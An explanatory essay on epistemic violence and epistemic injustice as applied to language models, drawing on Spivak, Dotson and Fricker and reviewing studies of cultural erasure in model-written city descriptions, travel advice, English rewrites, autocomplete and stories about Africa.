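# Can language models be configured to avoid epistemic violence toward marginalised cultures?

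## What epistemic violence means, and how a language model could commit it

Epistemic violence harms people as knowers by silencing them or overriding their own ways of understanding the world. The term comes from postcolonial theory, the study of how colonial rule affected the societies under it, both at the time and after it ended. Philosophers later defined the term more precisely, and in the last few years scholars have begun to apply it and related concepts to generative AI, software trained on huge collections of text and images to produce text or images.

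Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about history, medicine, law and religion for people all over the world. Their developers train them mostly on text from the web, where some peoples and languages appear constantly and others hardly at all. Developers can choose the training data, the later training, the instructions and the tests. Whether those choices can make a model represent non-Western knowledge fairly depends on what epistemic violence is.

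### Spivak's widows

The Indian literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak popularised the term "epistemic violence". In *Can the Subaltern Speak?* (1988), she asked whether people at the very bottom of a colonial society, such as illiterate peasants, tribal peoples and the poorest women, can make themselves heard at all. She called these people the subaltern. She used "epistemic violence" to name what colonialism did to them as knowers, describing it as a "far-flung, and heterogeneous project to constitute the colonial subject as Other".

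Spivak's main example is sati, the burning of a Hindu widow on her husband's funeral pyre, which the British abolished in 1829. She found two accounts of it. She summarised the British one as "White men are saving brown women from brown men." Indian defenders of the custom replied that the women wanted to die. Each account made the other look more plausible, and neither included a widow's testimony. Spivak read the police reports of the East India Company, which then governed much of India, and found lists of women whose names the clerks had mangled. She concluded that nobody could put together a voice from these lists.

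The two sides disagreed about what a free choice would look like. Under Hindu ritual rules, a widow who decided to burn and then turned back had committed a transgression and had to do penance, but the British officer supervising the pyre thought a widow showed real freedom if she let someone dissuade her. Both sides also overlooked the fact that widows could inherit property in Bengal, where the practice was common. The husband's relatives could therefore gain from a widow's death, which gave them a reason to praise her devotion when she was deciding whether to burn.

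Spivak calls the abolition of the custom admirable, but she argues that a policy can be right and still rest on speaking for people whom nobody asked. This can also be true of a well-meant correction to a chatbot. She also quotes the French philosopher Jacques Derrida on seventeenth-century Europeans who thought Egyptian script too sublime to decipher, so their admiration was as much an obstacle to reading it as contempt would have been.

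People from the same culture can also do the silencing. Spivak's essay ends with Bhubaneswari Bhaduri, a young woman who killed herself in Calcutta in 1926 and timed her death so that no one could attribute it to an illicit pregnancy. This was the only way she could find to speak, but her family still remembered her death as the result of a love affair. In *A Critique of Postcolonial Reason* (1999), Spivak explained that she wrote her best-known line, "the subaltern cannot speak", out of despair that nobody had understood Bhaduri, and that she was not blaming the colonial authorities for this.

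### Dotson's definition

Spivak was writing about empires. In *Tracking Epistemic Violence, Tracking Practices of Silencing* (2011), the American philosopher Kristie Dotson applies the idea of epistemic violence to conversation. Every speaker needs a listener who is willing and able to follow, and Dotson defines epistemic violence as a listener's failure to meet that need because of "pernicious ignorance".

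Dotson defines pernicious ignorance in two steps. Ignorance is reliable when it is consistent or follows from a predictable gap in what someone knows. A three-year-old's ignorance of voting in Michigan is reliable but harmless. Reliable ignorance becomes pernicious when it harms someone in a particular context, and judging whether it does requires looking at who holds power over whom. Epistemic violence therefore depends on the reliable ignorance, the harm and the failed exchange. "Intentions and culpability do not determine epistemic violence in testimony," Dotson writes, and she allows that even children can commit it. A single instance of silencing is not enough, however, because epistemic violence is a practice that continues until somebody changes it.

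It takes two forms. In *testimonial quieting*, the audience fails to recognise the speaker as someone who knows things. Dotson's example is Black women in the United States, whom others routinely fail to recognise as knowers. In *testimonial smothering*, the speaker cuts her own testimony short because she can see that her audience will not take it in. Calder, in *‘Testimonial Throttling’ and Epistemic Injustice*, lists Dotson's three conditions for this: the content is risky to voice, the audience has shown the speaker that it cannot handle that content, and this incapacity follows, or seems to follow, from pernicious ignorance. For example, a Black woman may say nothing about violence at home because she expects her listeners to take it only as confirmation of what they already think about Black men.

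Dotson told The Feminist Wire's *Feminists We Love* that she and her family became homeless when she was fifteen. She tried to explain to people what the family needed, "but they didn't know how to listen," and eventually she stopped talking. Some of those people were willing to help, so an account of epistemic violence that required ill will would miss her case.

### Three neighbouring concepts

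*Epistemic injustice* is a more common term in this literature than epistemic violence. The British philosopher Miranda Fricker coined it in a 2007 book to mean wronging someone in their capacity as a knower, and she described two kinds. *Testimonial injustice* occurs when prejudice leads people to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. Fricker's example is Tom Robinson, the Black defendant in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, who tells the truth to a white jury that will not believe him. *Hermeneutical injustice* occurs when a gap in shared concepts leaves a group unable to understand or explain its own experience. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women who suffered it had no accepted way to name it or object to it.

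Testimonial injustice closely resembles Dotson's quieting, but Fricker requires a prejudice in the listener, while Dotson requires only an ignorance that is reliable and harmful. *Epistemic violence and philosophy for children* (Gostomski and Piede, 2026) illustrates this difference with a case from a New York classroom. The pupils had read how the Lenape, the people indigenous to Manhattan, accepted $24 in trade goods from Dutch colonists. The Lenape understood the deal as an agreement to share the land, and the Dutch understood it as a sale. Most of the children wanted to discuss which group the land belonged to, and most decided for the Dutch, reasoning that a deal is a deal. Their question already assumed that land belongs to one owner at a time, so the Lenape understanding could only appear as a mistake about a contract. Gostomski and Piede call this epistemic violence because the fault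 lies in the norms of the discussion; they do not attribute it to hostility toward the Lenape.

The border is less clear than they would like. They also follow a classification that groups Dotson's silencing with Fricker's testimonial injustice, as failures that a community can repair with the concepts it already has. The classroom is still a good model of what a chatbot might do.

The Portuguese sociologist Boaventura de Sousa Santos uses the term *epistemicide* for the destruction of a whole system of knowledge. In Canada, for example, the government took Indigenous children from their families and placed them in residential schools that shamed them for their heritage, while the law stopped their elders from gathering for ceremonies. Unlike testimonial injustice, which a jury can commit in a single trial, epistemicide requires institutions and usually takes generations.

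### How developers make a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. To produce an answer, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats.

The weights get their first useful values in *pretraining*. Developers collect a very large corpus, run it through the model, and repeatedly adjust the weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. If the corpus contains many pages on the Dutch and Manhattan, and nearly all of them say that the Dutch "bought" the island, training makes "bought" the likely continuation. Pages that describe an agreement to share the land make "bought" less likely, roughly in proportion to their number. This can happen even if nobody at the company has a view on the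 Lenape. Developers can intervene by changing what they collect, which languages they include, what they filter out and how heavily they weight each source.

A pretrained model just continues text until *post-training* turns it into an assistant. In *fine-tuning*, developers continue the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions paired with good answers. They decide who writes the examples, what the examples cover, and whose terms they use.

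Next comes *preference training*, in which human or AI raters compare answers and the developer trains the model toward the ones they judge better. In a common version, the developer first fits a second model that gives each answer a score *r*, such that the probability of raters preferring answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If nine in ten raters prefer the answer that calls the deal a sale, and the tenth, who knows some Lenape history, prefers the other, the fitted scores differ by the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. If the developer trains hard toward high scores, the model can end up giving the majority's answer almost every time, even though the raters were split nine to one. The tenth rater's knowledge then has almost no effect on the model's answers. The outcome therefore depends on who the raters are, what written guidelines they work from, and how the developer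 combines their votes.

The final stage is *instructions* at the time of use. The company that runs a chatbot usually begins every conversation with written directions on tone, scope and caution, and users add their own. Instructions don't change the model's weights, so they are the cheapest way to intervene. Evaluation happens at every stage. Developers test successive versions and release the one that does best on whatever they chose to measure, so if they test nothing about the Lenape, they have no reason to notice a problem.

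### Can something without intentions commit epistemic violence?

Dotson's definition does not require intent, so a language model's lack of intentions does not rule out epistemic violence. A model that consistently describes Lenape agreements to share land as sales has a reliable gap in its knowledge. It also repeats the error to everyone who asks, so it meets Dotson's requirement of a practice almost automatically. Whether the gap is pernicious depends on the harm it causes, and the error does more harm in a pupil's only lesson on the subject than in a pub quiz.

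Dotson's third condition is harder to meet, because she writes about listeners, and a chatbot is a listener only when someone tells it something. If a Lenape user corrects the model and it politely restates its account of the sale, the exchange fails in the way she describes. More often, somebody else asks about the Lenape and no Lenape person is in the conversation. That case is closer to Spivak's widows, whom officials and nationalists discussed with each other. Both accounts are therefore necessary, Dotson's for what happens to users and Spivak's for what happens to people who are absent.

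Emerick argues in *The Violence of Silencing* that laws and institutions can do violence without any identifiable culprit, and that whom to hold responsible is a separate question. By the same reasoning, harm can occur through a model's answers while responsibility stays with the people who built the model, used it and believed it. A sceptic can fairly object to the verb "commit" on the grounds that a listener has to be someone with a duty to listen, and software has no duties. That objection is weaker against the claim that harm occurs.

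In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) point out that ordinary testimonial injustice needs only a listener who gives a speaker too little credit, while testimonial injustice involving a machine also needs people who give the machine too much. They distinguish four forms of epistemic injustice involving generative AI.

*Amplified testimonial injustice* occurs when a model reproduces socially biased views from its training data. Kay and colleagues give the example of a test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In January 2023, NewsGuard asked ChatGPT to write up 100 known false narratives, and it complied with 80. Two months later, a version running the newer GPT-4 model complied with all 100. One text denied the mass detention of Uyghurs in China and described the camps as vocational training centres, contradicting the testimony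 of people held there. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the test was a simulation. Because NewsGuard had asked for the falsehoods, the test measured compliance, and we can't infer from it what the system would have said to someone who wanted to learn about Uyghurs.

In *manipulative testimonial injustice*, people deliberately use a model to discredit others. Users of the forum 4chan circulated a guide to generating racist and antisemitic propaganda with Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, and the investigative group Bellingcat reproduced the results. Only the people involved intend the harm. Preventing it depends more on safeguards against misuse than on cultural knowledge.

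*Hermeneutical ignorance* occurs when a model lacks the interpretive means to understand some human experience, and so erases or distorts it. This is the form closest to the Manhattan classroom. The example is a set of pictures from the image generator Midjourney, in which Native Americans, Japanese feudal warriors and others pose for group selfies with the same broad American grin. Spanish conquistadors beam next to Aztec warriors. The evidence is thin, since it consists of one blogger's comments on one slideshow, but it is a very good illustration because the pictures misrepresent every group even though they include them all and make nobody look bad.

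*Access injustice* occurs when people get unequal information depending on who they are. Researchers asked GPT-3.5 about airstrikes in several languages. On average, it gave a lower death toll in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language, for a Turkish strike on alleged Kurdish militants, and lower tolls in Hebrew than in Arabic for Israeli strikes. Speakers of different languages can therefore get different death tolls for the same strike, though the gap alone does not show which figure is more accurate.

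All four examples involve systems from 2023 or earlier, which developers have since replaced, so they show which kinds of harm can occur but not how common each is now. Kay and colleagues argue that hermeneutical ignorance comes from the limits of current technology, since models lack the bodily and cultural experience through which people come to understand one another. If so, developers could reduce it but could not eliminate it through training. Mollema (2025), in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, goes further and describes language models as automating epistemicide. That charge belongs with the later dispute over data and framing.

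### Is "violence" the right word?

Many readers will already have objected to the word "violence". New Discourses' *Epistemic Violence*, an entry in a polemical dictionary from a website hostile to this school of thought, calls the term an exaggeration. It also warns that if people come to regard a failure to listen as violence, some will feel entitled to respond with physical violence. Readers who don't share the site's politics can still see the point. Emerick reports a similar objection from philosophers, that defining violence too broadly weakens the word.

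Emerick replies that people are more than bodies. He argues that physical assault and the worst non-physical wrongs both violate a person's integrity, or wholeness. Someone whom others systematically prevent from giving and receiving knowledge loses part of what makes them a person among others. He judges violence by its outcome because the victim is concerned with what happened, not with what anyone meant by it. He says readers who still dislike the word "violence" can replace it with "violation of the integrity of a person" without changing his argument.

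That offer answers New Discourses fairly well, because the supposed licence to hit back depends on the word. It also limits how freely people can use the term. If the test is damage to someone's standing or capacity as a knower, then a chatbot that garbles the name of a festival has only made an error. Emerick notes that a parent who puts a child-proof lock on the cleaning cupboard frustrates the toddler without doing violence to it. Similarly, a model does not silence anyone merely by disagreeing with a user or declining a request. The word fits when a system that many others trust repeatedly passes over or overwrites the same people in the same way.

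### What fair representation could require

If these are the harms, a fair model would have to avoid each of them, which gives four requirements. The Manhattan deal can illustrate all four.

*Inclusion* means that the group appears at all. An answer that begins with the Dutch landing on an empty island leaves out the Lenape. *Accuracy* means that the answer's claims about the group are true, including claims about what its members meant by what they did. An answer can include the Lenape and still be inaccurate if it claims that they sold their land. The philosopher José Medina, whom Kay and colleagues cite, distinguishes between a group being unseen and being visible but misunderstood. More text about a group might make it visible but worsen the misunderstanding if outsiders wrote the text.

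*Recognition as a source of knowledge* is Dotson's concern. An answer might describe the Lenape view correctly, but as a colourful belief that some people once held, and then explain what really happened in Dutch terms. To meet this requirement, it would have to treat the Lenape understanding as a rival account of the deal that could turn out to be the better one. A model need not agree with every traditional claim, since people of every culture are sometimes wrong, but it must not give a claim less credit because of who makes it.

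The remaining requirement is *a say in how one is represented*. Spivak's essay distinguishes two German verbs that English translates as "represent": *darstellen*, to portray someone, and *vertreten*, to speak or act on someone's behalf. Spivak complains that Western intellectuals confuse the two. They present their own portrayal of the oppressed as the oppressed speaking for themselves, and hide their own role in it. A chatbot that writes "the Lenape believe" in an even tone, with no visible author, invites the same confusion. Its description may be excellent, but no Lenape person appointed it to speak for them.

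Inclusion, accuracy and recognition all concern how a model portrays a culture, so a reader who knows the culture can check them in the model's answers. The answers don't show whether the people portrayed had a say, because that depends on who chose the corpus, wrote the examples, rated the replies and could refuse. People who have a say may also use it in ways that conflict with the other requirements. Some may prefer a simplified common image for political ends, a tactic that Spivak named strategic essentialism. Others may want a ceremony kept out of the training data, in which case leaving it out is the fair choice.

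## How the harm shows in what models write

Several research teams have checked models' answers for inclusion, accuracy and recognition. Most look for *erasure*, which means leaving a culture out or reducing it to one or two traits. They study the kinds of text people request every day, such as travel tips, edited emails and short stories, whereas other researchers measure a model's values with survey questions.

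Anyone who claims that something is missing has to say what should have been there. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) break that claim into six parts in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (natural language processing). Suppose a chatbot writes only that the Dutch bought Manhattan. The *target* is what is missing, here the Lenape understanding of the deal. The *object of analysis* is where it is missing, here the chatbot's answer. The *base knowledge* is what the answer should draw on, such as the historical record of both sides. The *background conditions* are unjust patterns that the answer should not repeat, such as a long run of histories told by colonists. The *alternative* is a better answer that repeats them less, and the *de-emphasis* is the difference between that answer and the actual one.

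An omission alone does not count as erasure. Liu and colleagues give the example of a news report about men who posed as police officers to rob tourists in Edinburgh. A summarising program dropped every mention of nationality, including that of the Chilean and Chinese victims. Liu and colleagues declined to call this erasure because they could not identify a harmful pattern that the summary repeated. They also reviewed nine earlier papers on erasure, and often had to infer the better alternative from what the researchers had measured because the papers rarely stated it.

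### Descriptions of cities

The best-known test of cultural erasure is one of those nine papers, *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (Qadri, Davani and colleagues, 2025), which reports two studies run at Google. In the first, the researchers asked PaLM, a Google model from 2022, to describe 50 cities across the continents. They used five prompts per city and collected ten answers to each, for a total of 2,500 descriptions. Eleven professional data labellers from India marked which themes each description touched on, such as culture, economy, history or social issues. Three of them rated each description, and a theme counted if at least two marked it.

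Eight of the ten cities that scored highest on culture were Western, and nine of the ten lowest were in Africa or Asia. On the economy, African and Asian cities took seven of the top ten places, and African cities had the highest share of economic descriptions of any continent, about 20%. Qadri and colleagues see this as an old division, in which Western media present the North as the home of civilisation and the South as a place in need of development.

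About 21% of PaLM's descriptions of African cities mentioned culture, even though one of the five prompts explicitly requested a few paragraphs about the city's culture. That prompt alone would have produced 20% if PaLM had always followed it. So PaLM either hardly ever mentioned the culture of African cities unprompted or often failed to describe it on request.

The labellers marked themes but did not check facts. One description calls Nigeria's "capital and largest city" its commercial nerve centre, but Lagos is the largest city and Abuja has been the capital since 1991. The description still served as a good example of the economic theme. The study therefore measures something closer to simplification than to accuracy.

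Qadri and colleagues chose cities because researchers can list them in the same way for every continent, while countries record ethnicity differently or not at all. Cities also represent whole peoples in news, finance and tourism, so a shallow description of Lagos probably affects how outsiders see Nigerians. But a city cannot represent people who live in the countryside, each of the peoples who share it, or people it displaced. For example, a description of the museums in New York, one of the cities studied, would count as rich in culture even if it never mentioned the Lenape. The labellers' instructions gave art, architecture, museums and language as examples of culture, which favours cities with famous galleries. Qadri and colleagues concede that the labellers may not have known enough about so many places to judge them well.

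Liu and colleagues infer that the better alternative in this study is equal treatment, where descriptions of Southern places include as much about culture as descriptions of Northern ones. That is a reasonable standard for a general description. One of PaLM's answers names Mogadishu as the capital of Somalia and goes straight on to the civil war. The war belongs in the description, but so do other aspects of such an old city.

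### Travel recommendations

The second study used PaLM 2, the successor model, through Google's paid service for developers. Each prompt named an interest and asked for a destination, for example "I like art. Which city should I visit?" Ten samples for each combination of seven interests and four kinds of application gave 280 responses.

None of the responses named a city in Central, Western or Eastern Africa, Central Asia, the Caribbean, Polynesia, Melanesia or Micronesia, which are eight of the 22 sub-regions in the analysis. Southern Europe appeared in 49% of the responses. Even within the favoured regions, the recommendations centred on a few cities. London accounted for every mention of Northern Europe, and Paris for 94% of mentions of Western Europe. Southern Asia was recommended often only when users wanted a spiritual journey, and the few African recommendations went mainly to users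 who wanted "authentic places".

It is harder to say which places a travel recommendation should have included, because it has to leave out almost everywhere. Qadri and colleagues call a sub-region minimally represented if it appears in at most 10% of responses. Their figures average about 2.4 sub-regions per response, so under an even split each sub-region would appear in about 11% of responses. A sub-region therefore needs nearly an equal share to avoid the label, whether it is Micronesia, with roughly half a million people, or Eastern Africa, with more than 400 million. A traveller who likes museums has no reason to expect equal shares. The results for Africa are still damning, because three of its five sub-regions scored zero on every interest, including history, architecture and "cultural experiences".

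### Do newer models do the same?

Google replaced both versions of PaLM long ago. Newer audits use different methods, so they can show whether the general pattern persists but not how much it has changed.

The largest study is *The silicon gaze*, by Kerche, Zook and Graham, published in January 2026. Between March and May 2025, they put 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each question named two places and required the model to choose one, for instance whether Germany or Brazil was safer. They asked about every pair in both orders. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times and lost a point if the model chose the other place both times. France ranked first for having more "artsy" people, and much of Africa ranked near the bottom, although Egypt, Nigeria and Ethiopia did better. African countries also held most of the lowest ranks for having "smarter"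 people.

An ordinary user who asks ChatGPT for the best country in the world gets a long, diplomatic answer with several criteria. Forcing a one-word choice removes that diplomacy, so the rankings are better evidence of the model's leanings than of what people usually read. The audit also covered neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro. According to Kerche and Graham (2026), in *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, the neighbourhood rankings closely followed existing social and racial divides, which a study of whole cities would miss.

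The most similar newer study to the travel study is *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (March 2026), which covers ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek. All three put the United States first more often than any other travel destination, though DeepSeek, unlike the other two, leaned toward European cities for weekend trips. The favourite is no longer Southern Europe, but the recommendations still cluster in rich, already popular countries. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) cites earlier findings that models also give fewer locations and less detail when users ask about travel in poorer countries.

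The pattern therefore persisted after PaLM and appeared in the products of at least three companies. The results may not hold for models released since the March audit, which are far more capable. But greater capability might not help much, because a model can know more about Mali and still not recommend Timbuktu. *Position* (2026), a paper on how training shapes a model's behaviour, points out that the field has no systematic way to measure which cultures are most prone to erasure, or to predict erasure before a model's release. Until somebody runs the same test on successive models, claims of improvement or decline will rest on comparisons like these.

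### What happens to people's own English

Erasure can also affect how people express themselves. Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English have their own vocabulary, grammar and forms of politeness, and many of their speakers use chatbots to tidy up their emails. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) gave 1,490 emails, social media posts and news articles to five small open models. Each model rewrote every text under three instructions: make it more professional and grammatical, improve its clarity, and improve it while preserving the writer's cultural voice. This produced 22,350 rewrites.

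They scored each rewrite in two ways. The Identity Erasure Rate is the share of cultural markers that disappear:

(markers in the original − markers in the rewrite) / markers in the original.

The Semantic Preservation Score measures how well a rewrite keeps the meaning of the original. Software converts both texts into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings, and compares the vectors' directions. A score of 1 means that they point the same way.

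Their example is a sentence of Indian office English, "Kindly do the needful and revert back at the earliest." A model rewrites it as "Please complete the task and respond promptly." The request is the same, so the meaning score would be high. But the model has removed "kindly", "do the needful" and "revert back", so the erasure rate is 3/3, or 1. If it had kept "revert back", the rate would have been 2/3.

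Across all the rewrites, the average erasure rate was about 10% and the average meaning score was 0.75. The whole collection contains only 624 markers, and more than half of the texts have none. The erasure average appears to count those texts as zeros, which would lower it. When Navneet and colleagues counted the markers instead, they found that the models had removed 53% of them under the instruction to sound professional. The models removed politeness forms most often (72%), followed by grammatical features (56%) and vocabulary (37%). For example, "Respected sir" became "Hello". In Indian English, "kindly" conveys a respect for someone's rank that "please" does not.

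Marker removal explained only about 6% of the variation in the meaning scores, so Navneet and colleagues conclude that writers do not have to choose between their own voice and clarity. The ranking of the models leaves some doubt, because those that removed more markers also kept the meaning better. Mistral-7B ranked first on both measures, Qwen3-8B ranked last, and the other three fell between them in the same order. A model that removes few markers may simply be a poorer editor, though five models are too few to settle the matter.

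Telling the models to preserve the writer's cultural voice cut the average erasure rate by 29% compared with telling them to sound professional, and the meaning score rose slightly. In a trial on 200 texts, Navneet and colleagues cut erasure by 47% by tagging the markers in advance and making the software copy them. Having the software write five versions and pick the one with the best balance of the two scores cut it by 31%. In Mistral-7B, however, the instruction to preserve cultural voice also raised the share of cases in which a marker survived in form but lost its function, such as a "kindly" that no longer showed deference, from 8% to 23%.

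Navneet and colleagues treat a rewrite that keeps every marker as the better alternative. They can compare each rewrite with the original text, which makes a loss much easier to establish than a missing travel destination. But they did not ask any speakers of these varieties what they wanted. An employee in Pune writing to her director may need "kindly", while a colleague applying for a job in Chicago may be using the chatbot to remove it.

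Whether the loss is a harm also depends on whose English disappears. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models rewrote academic abstracts, and researchers then tested whether a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, could still identify the author's native language. The classifier recognised as few as 11% of the British texts in one set of older papers, and it labelled more texts as American. British academics might find this annoying, but people have rarely doubted their knowledge because they use British spelling, so the background condition that would turn the loss into a harm is missing. Speakers of Indian and Nigerian English, by contrast, have often met people who take their usage for bad English.

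### Writing with suggestions

Autocomplete offers suggestions while the writer is still deciding what to say, whereas a model that tidies an email starts from the writer's own words. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and to email their boss about a two-week leave. They randomly gave some participants inline suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. This study has an advantage over the others because the researchers could use what comparable Indians wrote without help as the better alternative, rather than having to imagine one.

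The software's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. No Indian participant in the first-choice logs wrote about the celebrity it suggested first. Indian participants took about half of their text from suggestions, more than the Americans did, and had to alter suggestions more often.

The suggestions changed writing style more than choice of topic. Three of 24 Indians chose Christmas without suggestions, and five of 36 did with them. The number of essays about sushi rose from zero to three. A classifier that predicted whether an Indian or an American had written an essay was right 91% of the time without suggestions and 84% of the time with them. On the emails, which don't mention topics like biryani or Bollywood that could identify the writer's culture, its accuracy fell from 83% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have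 scored 55%. Grammar correction does not explain this, since the suggestions did not significantly reduce errors in the Indian essays. The suggestions also moved Indian essays toward unaided American ones more than they moved American essays toward unaided Indian ones, though both shifts were small.

Agarwal and colleagues also compared essays on the same subject. Without suggestions, one participant's Diwali essay described family worship of the goddess Lakshmi, earthen lamps and the honouring of cows. With suggestions, another participant wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations" and "happiness and warmth". Descriptions of biryani lost their regional recipes and side dishes and became "rich" and "flavorful". The essays are by different writers, so some of the contrast may be chance, and the second Diwali essay still mentions oil lamps and fireworks. But it could describe almost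 any holiday, and readers would take it for an insider's account because it appears under the name of someone who celebrates Diwali.

This differs from Dotson's testimonial smothering because the participants accepted a convenient phrase when they could have kept typing, and none of them kept quiet about Lakshmi for fear of the audience. The result is worrying because the same product nudges many people in the same direction, so small losses add up.

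Boisnard (2026), in *The Algorithmic Unconscious*, applies Spivak's term, epistemic violence, to a similar process in Arabic. He argues that models treat Darija, the everyday Arabic of Morocco, as a noisy version of Modern Standard Arabic and pull it toward the standard form, because training rewards accuracy on common forms far more than on rare ones. The mechanism is plausible, but Boisnard relies on other people's research for it. He measured token counts himself and found that the same sentences take from 1.6 to nearly 4 times as many tokens in Arabic as in English, depending on the system, which makes Arabic more expensive to process.

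### Stories and answers about Africa

The evidence so far mostly concerns what a model includes and how it phrases things. It is harder to test whether a model recognises marginalised cultures as sources of knowledge. McKenna and Tshuma, two academics in South Africa, tried to test this in *Insidious by Design* (2026) by reading model outputs closely. Between September 2025 and February 2026 they used ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, mostly in the free versions. They asked each chatbot to complete two stories, one about a character getting out of bed and one about a character collecting a school-leaving certificate. They repeated both stories with twelve names that suggest different communities, which gave 96 stories. They also asked each chatbot four questions about development, such as "How can African countries achieve development?"

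In the stories McKenna and Tshuma discuss, characters with Black African names tended to live in poor areas, rely on their family's sacrifices and hope for a better life, while characters with Afrikaner names had plans. In ChatGPT's stories, for example, Mthokozisi Sithole keeps a notebook of goals that "sometimes felt impossibly big", while Schalk has a timetable that runs up to joining the engineering society in February. The stories also focused on women's feelings and relationships but on men's careers. None of the stories was hostile, and McKenna and Tshuma argue that their warmth makes the pattern harder to notice.

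A little context could change the defaults. ChatGPT first gave a character named Sioux McKenna a flat overlooking Central Park in New York. When the real McKenna tried again while logged in to her own account, the character became a researcher in Makhanda, the South African town where McKenna works.

McKenna and Tshuma rightly call their findings suggestive rather than definitive. They collected one story for each combination of name, prompt and chatbot, so chance could account for any single contrast. Only some characters had surnames. The same two people chose the names and interpreted the stories, and they report patterns without counting them. The racial contrast is credible because it was consistent across four companies' products, but measuring its size would require a larger study with independent raters.

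It is also hard to say what the models should write instead. McKenna and Tshuma object to stories that define Black characters through family duty, but they also endorse Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become who they are through their relationships with others. A story about Mthokozisi's bursary and timetable that gave him no family would fit neither aim. They answer that the models portray communal life from an individualist perspective, as either a burden or a charming oddity. The distinction makes sense, but applying it takes a sensitive reader, and it would be hard to turn into a score.

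The 16 answers on development followed mainstream development economics, with short caveats about colonialism. None mentioned the theory that colonial extraction produced underdevelopment, which the historian Walter Rodney set out in 1972, and none cited the Egyptian economist Samir Amin. The Zambian economist Dambisa Moyo, a critic of foreign aid, appeared once, as proof that aid is debated. In their boldest claim, McKenna and Tshuma describe the absence of African feminist scholars from these answers as a form of epistemicide.

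Sixteen answers are too few to justify that word. No prompt asked for scholars or theories, and McKenna and Tshuma do not report how many Western scholars the answers named. If the answers hardly named anyone, the missing African names show little by themselves. The missing African theory is better evidence, because an answer can use Rodney's argument to explain why some countries are poor without mentioning him. McKenna and Tshuma think the theory is missing because the African tradition is too rare in the training data to surface. But they acknowledge that the models can write about African thinkers on request, so the models must have learned some of that tradition, and their answers omit it unless a user already knows to ask.

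## Changing the training corpus: what is missing, what is lost and who consents

McKenna and Tshuma attributed chatbots' omission of African theory to their training data. If they are right, developers could collect more text, but a larger scrape of the web does little for languages with very little text online and nothing for knowledge that has never been written down. Where a people appears mainly in what outsiders wrote about them, it can give the outsiders' version even more weight.

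### Languages that are barely online

Khanna and Li's *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) compares how strong each of the world's 7,613 living languages is among its speakers with how visible it is online. Their strength score combines the number of first-language speakers with a standard scale of whether parents still pass the language on and institutions support it. Their visibility score combines the language's presence in Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages that many developers train on), Wikipedia, the sharing site Hugging Face and a catalogue of language archives.

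They then sorted the languages into four categories. *Strongholds* (33% of languages) score high on both measures, and *Fading Voices* (36%) score low on both. *Digital Echoes* (6%) have shrinking communities but plenty of material online, often because of religious use or an active diaspora. *Invisible Giants* (27%) have strong communities but almost nothing online. Khanna and Li open with Javanese, which has more than 69 million speakers but very little content on the platforms that matter for training. Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and far more content than would be expected for a language of that size. They conclude that visibility follows investment in things such as keyboards, spell-checkers and schools, and that this investment followed colonial lines. They therefore object to the usual term "low-resource language", because it makes a political result sound like a property of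 the language.

The categories are less exact than they look. Their shares add up to 102%. Khanna and Li write that they split the languages at the median of each score, but their figures put 60% of languages above the median for strength, when at most half can be. They also write that the roughly 2,000 Invisible Giants have "millions of speakers", but fewer than 500 languages in the world have even one million, so many of the Invisible Giants must be quite small.

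The contrast between Javanese and Icelandic holds despite these problems, and so does the practical point. Javanese speakers could produce much more text if they wanted to and had good tools for it, but a language with forty elderly speakers may never have enough text to train on, whatever anyone spends. Khanna and Li also warn of a loop in which poor chatbots discourage people from using their language online, which leaves less text for the next model. That is plausible, but their data cover only one point in time, and they acknowledge that they can't show whether the gaps are widening.

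### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Millions of web pages in a language can still leave out much of what its speakers know. The United Nations Development Programme article *From data subjects to digital sovereigns* (2025) points out that many Indigenous peoples hold their data in daily life, in practices and in memories of the land. A potter's apprentice learns when the clay is ready by handling it. A model can learn a written description of that, but the apprentice knows more than the description contains.

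Recording speech can close part of this gap. Google is funding Project Vaani, which aims to collect more than 150,000 hours of audio from every district in India, according to ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026). The recordings should capture dialects that people speak but rarely write.

What people choose to record matters as well. Yásnaya Elena Aguilar Gil, a linguist from Mexico who speaks Ayuujk, objects to treating a language as heritage, like a dance or a textile. A dance happens at a particular time, whereas people use a language all day, including when they argue, think and dream. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) reports her complaint that governments encourage storytelling apps in Indigenous languages but no systems for healthcare, justice or public administration. She calls this *glottowashing*,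 the appearance of making room for a language without doing so. Similarly, a model trained only on Ayuujk folk tales might tell a good story but be useless to a patient trying to describe a pain.

### Text that outsiders wrote

A corpus can contain plenty of text in a people's language and still represent them poorly because of who wrote it. Khanna and Li note that commercial language software still relies heavily on translations and grammars that missionaries produced in colonial times. A missionary's grammar can be very good linguistics, but the accompanying texts were mostly ones the missionaries wanted people to read. A model that learns a language from these texts picks up its words but little of what its speakers would have said.

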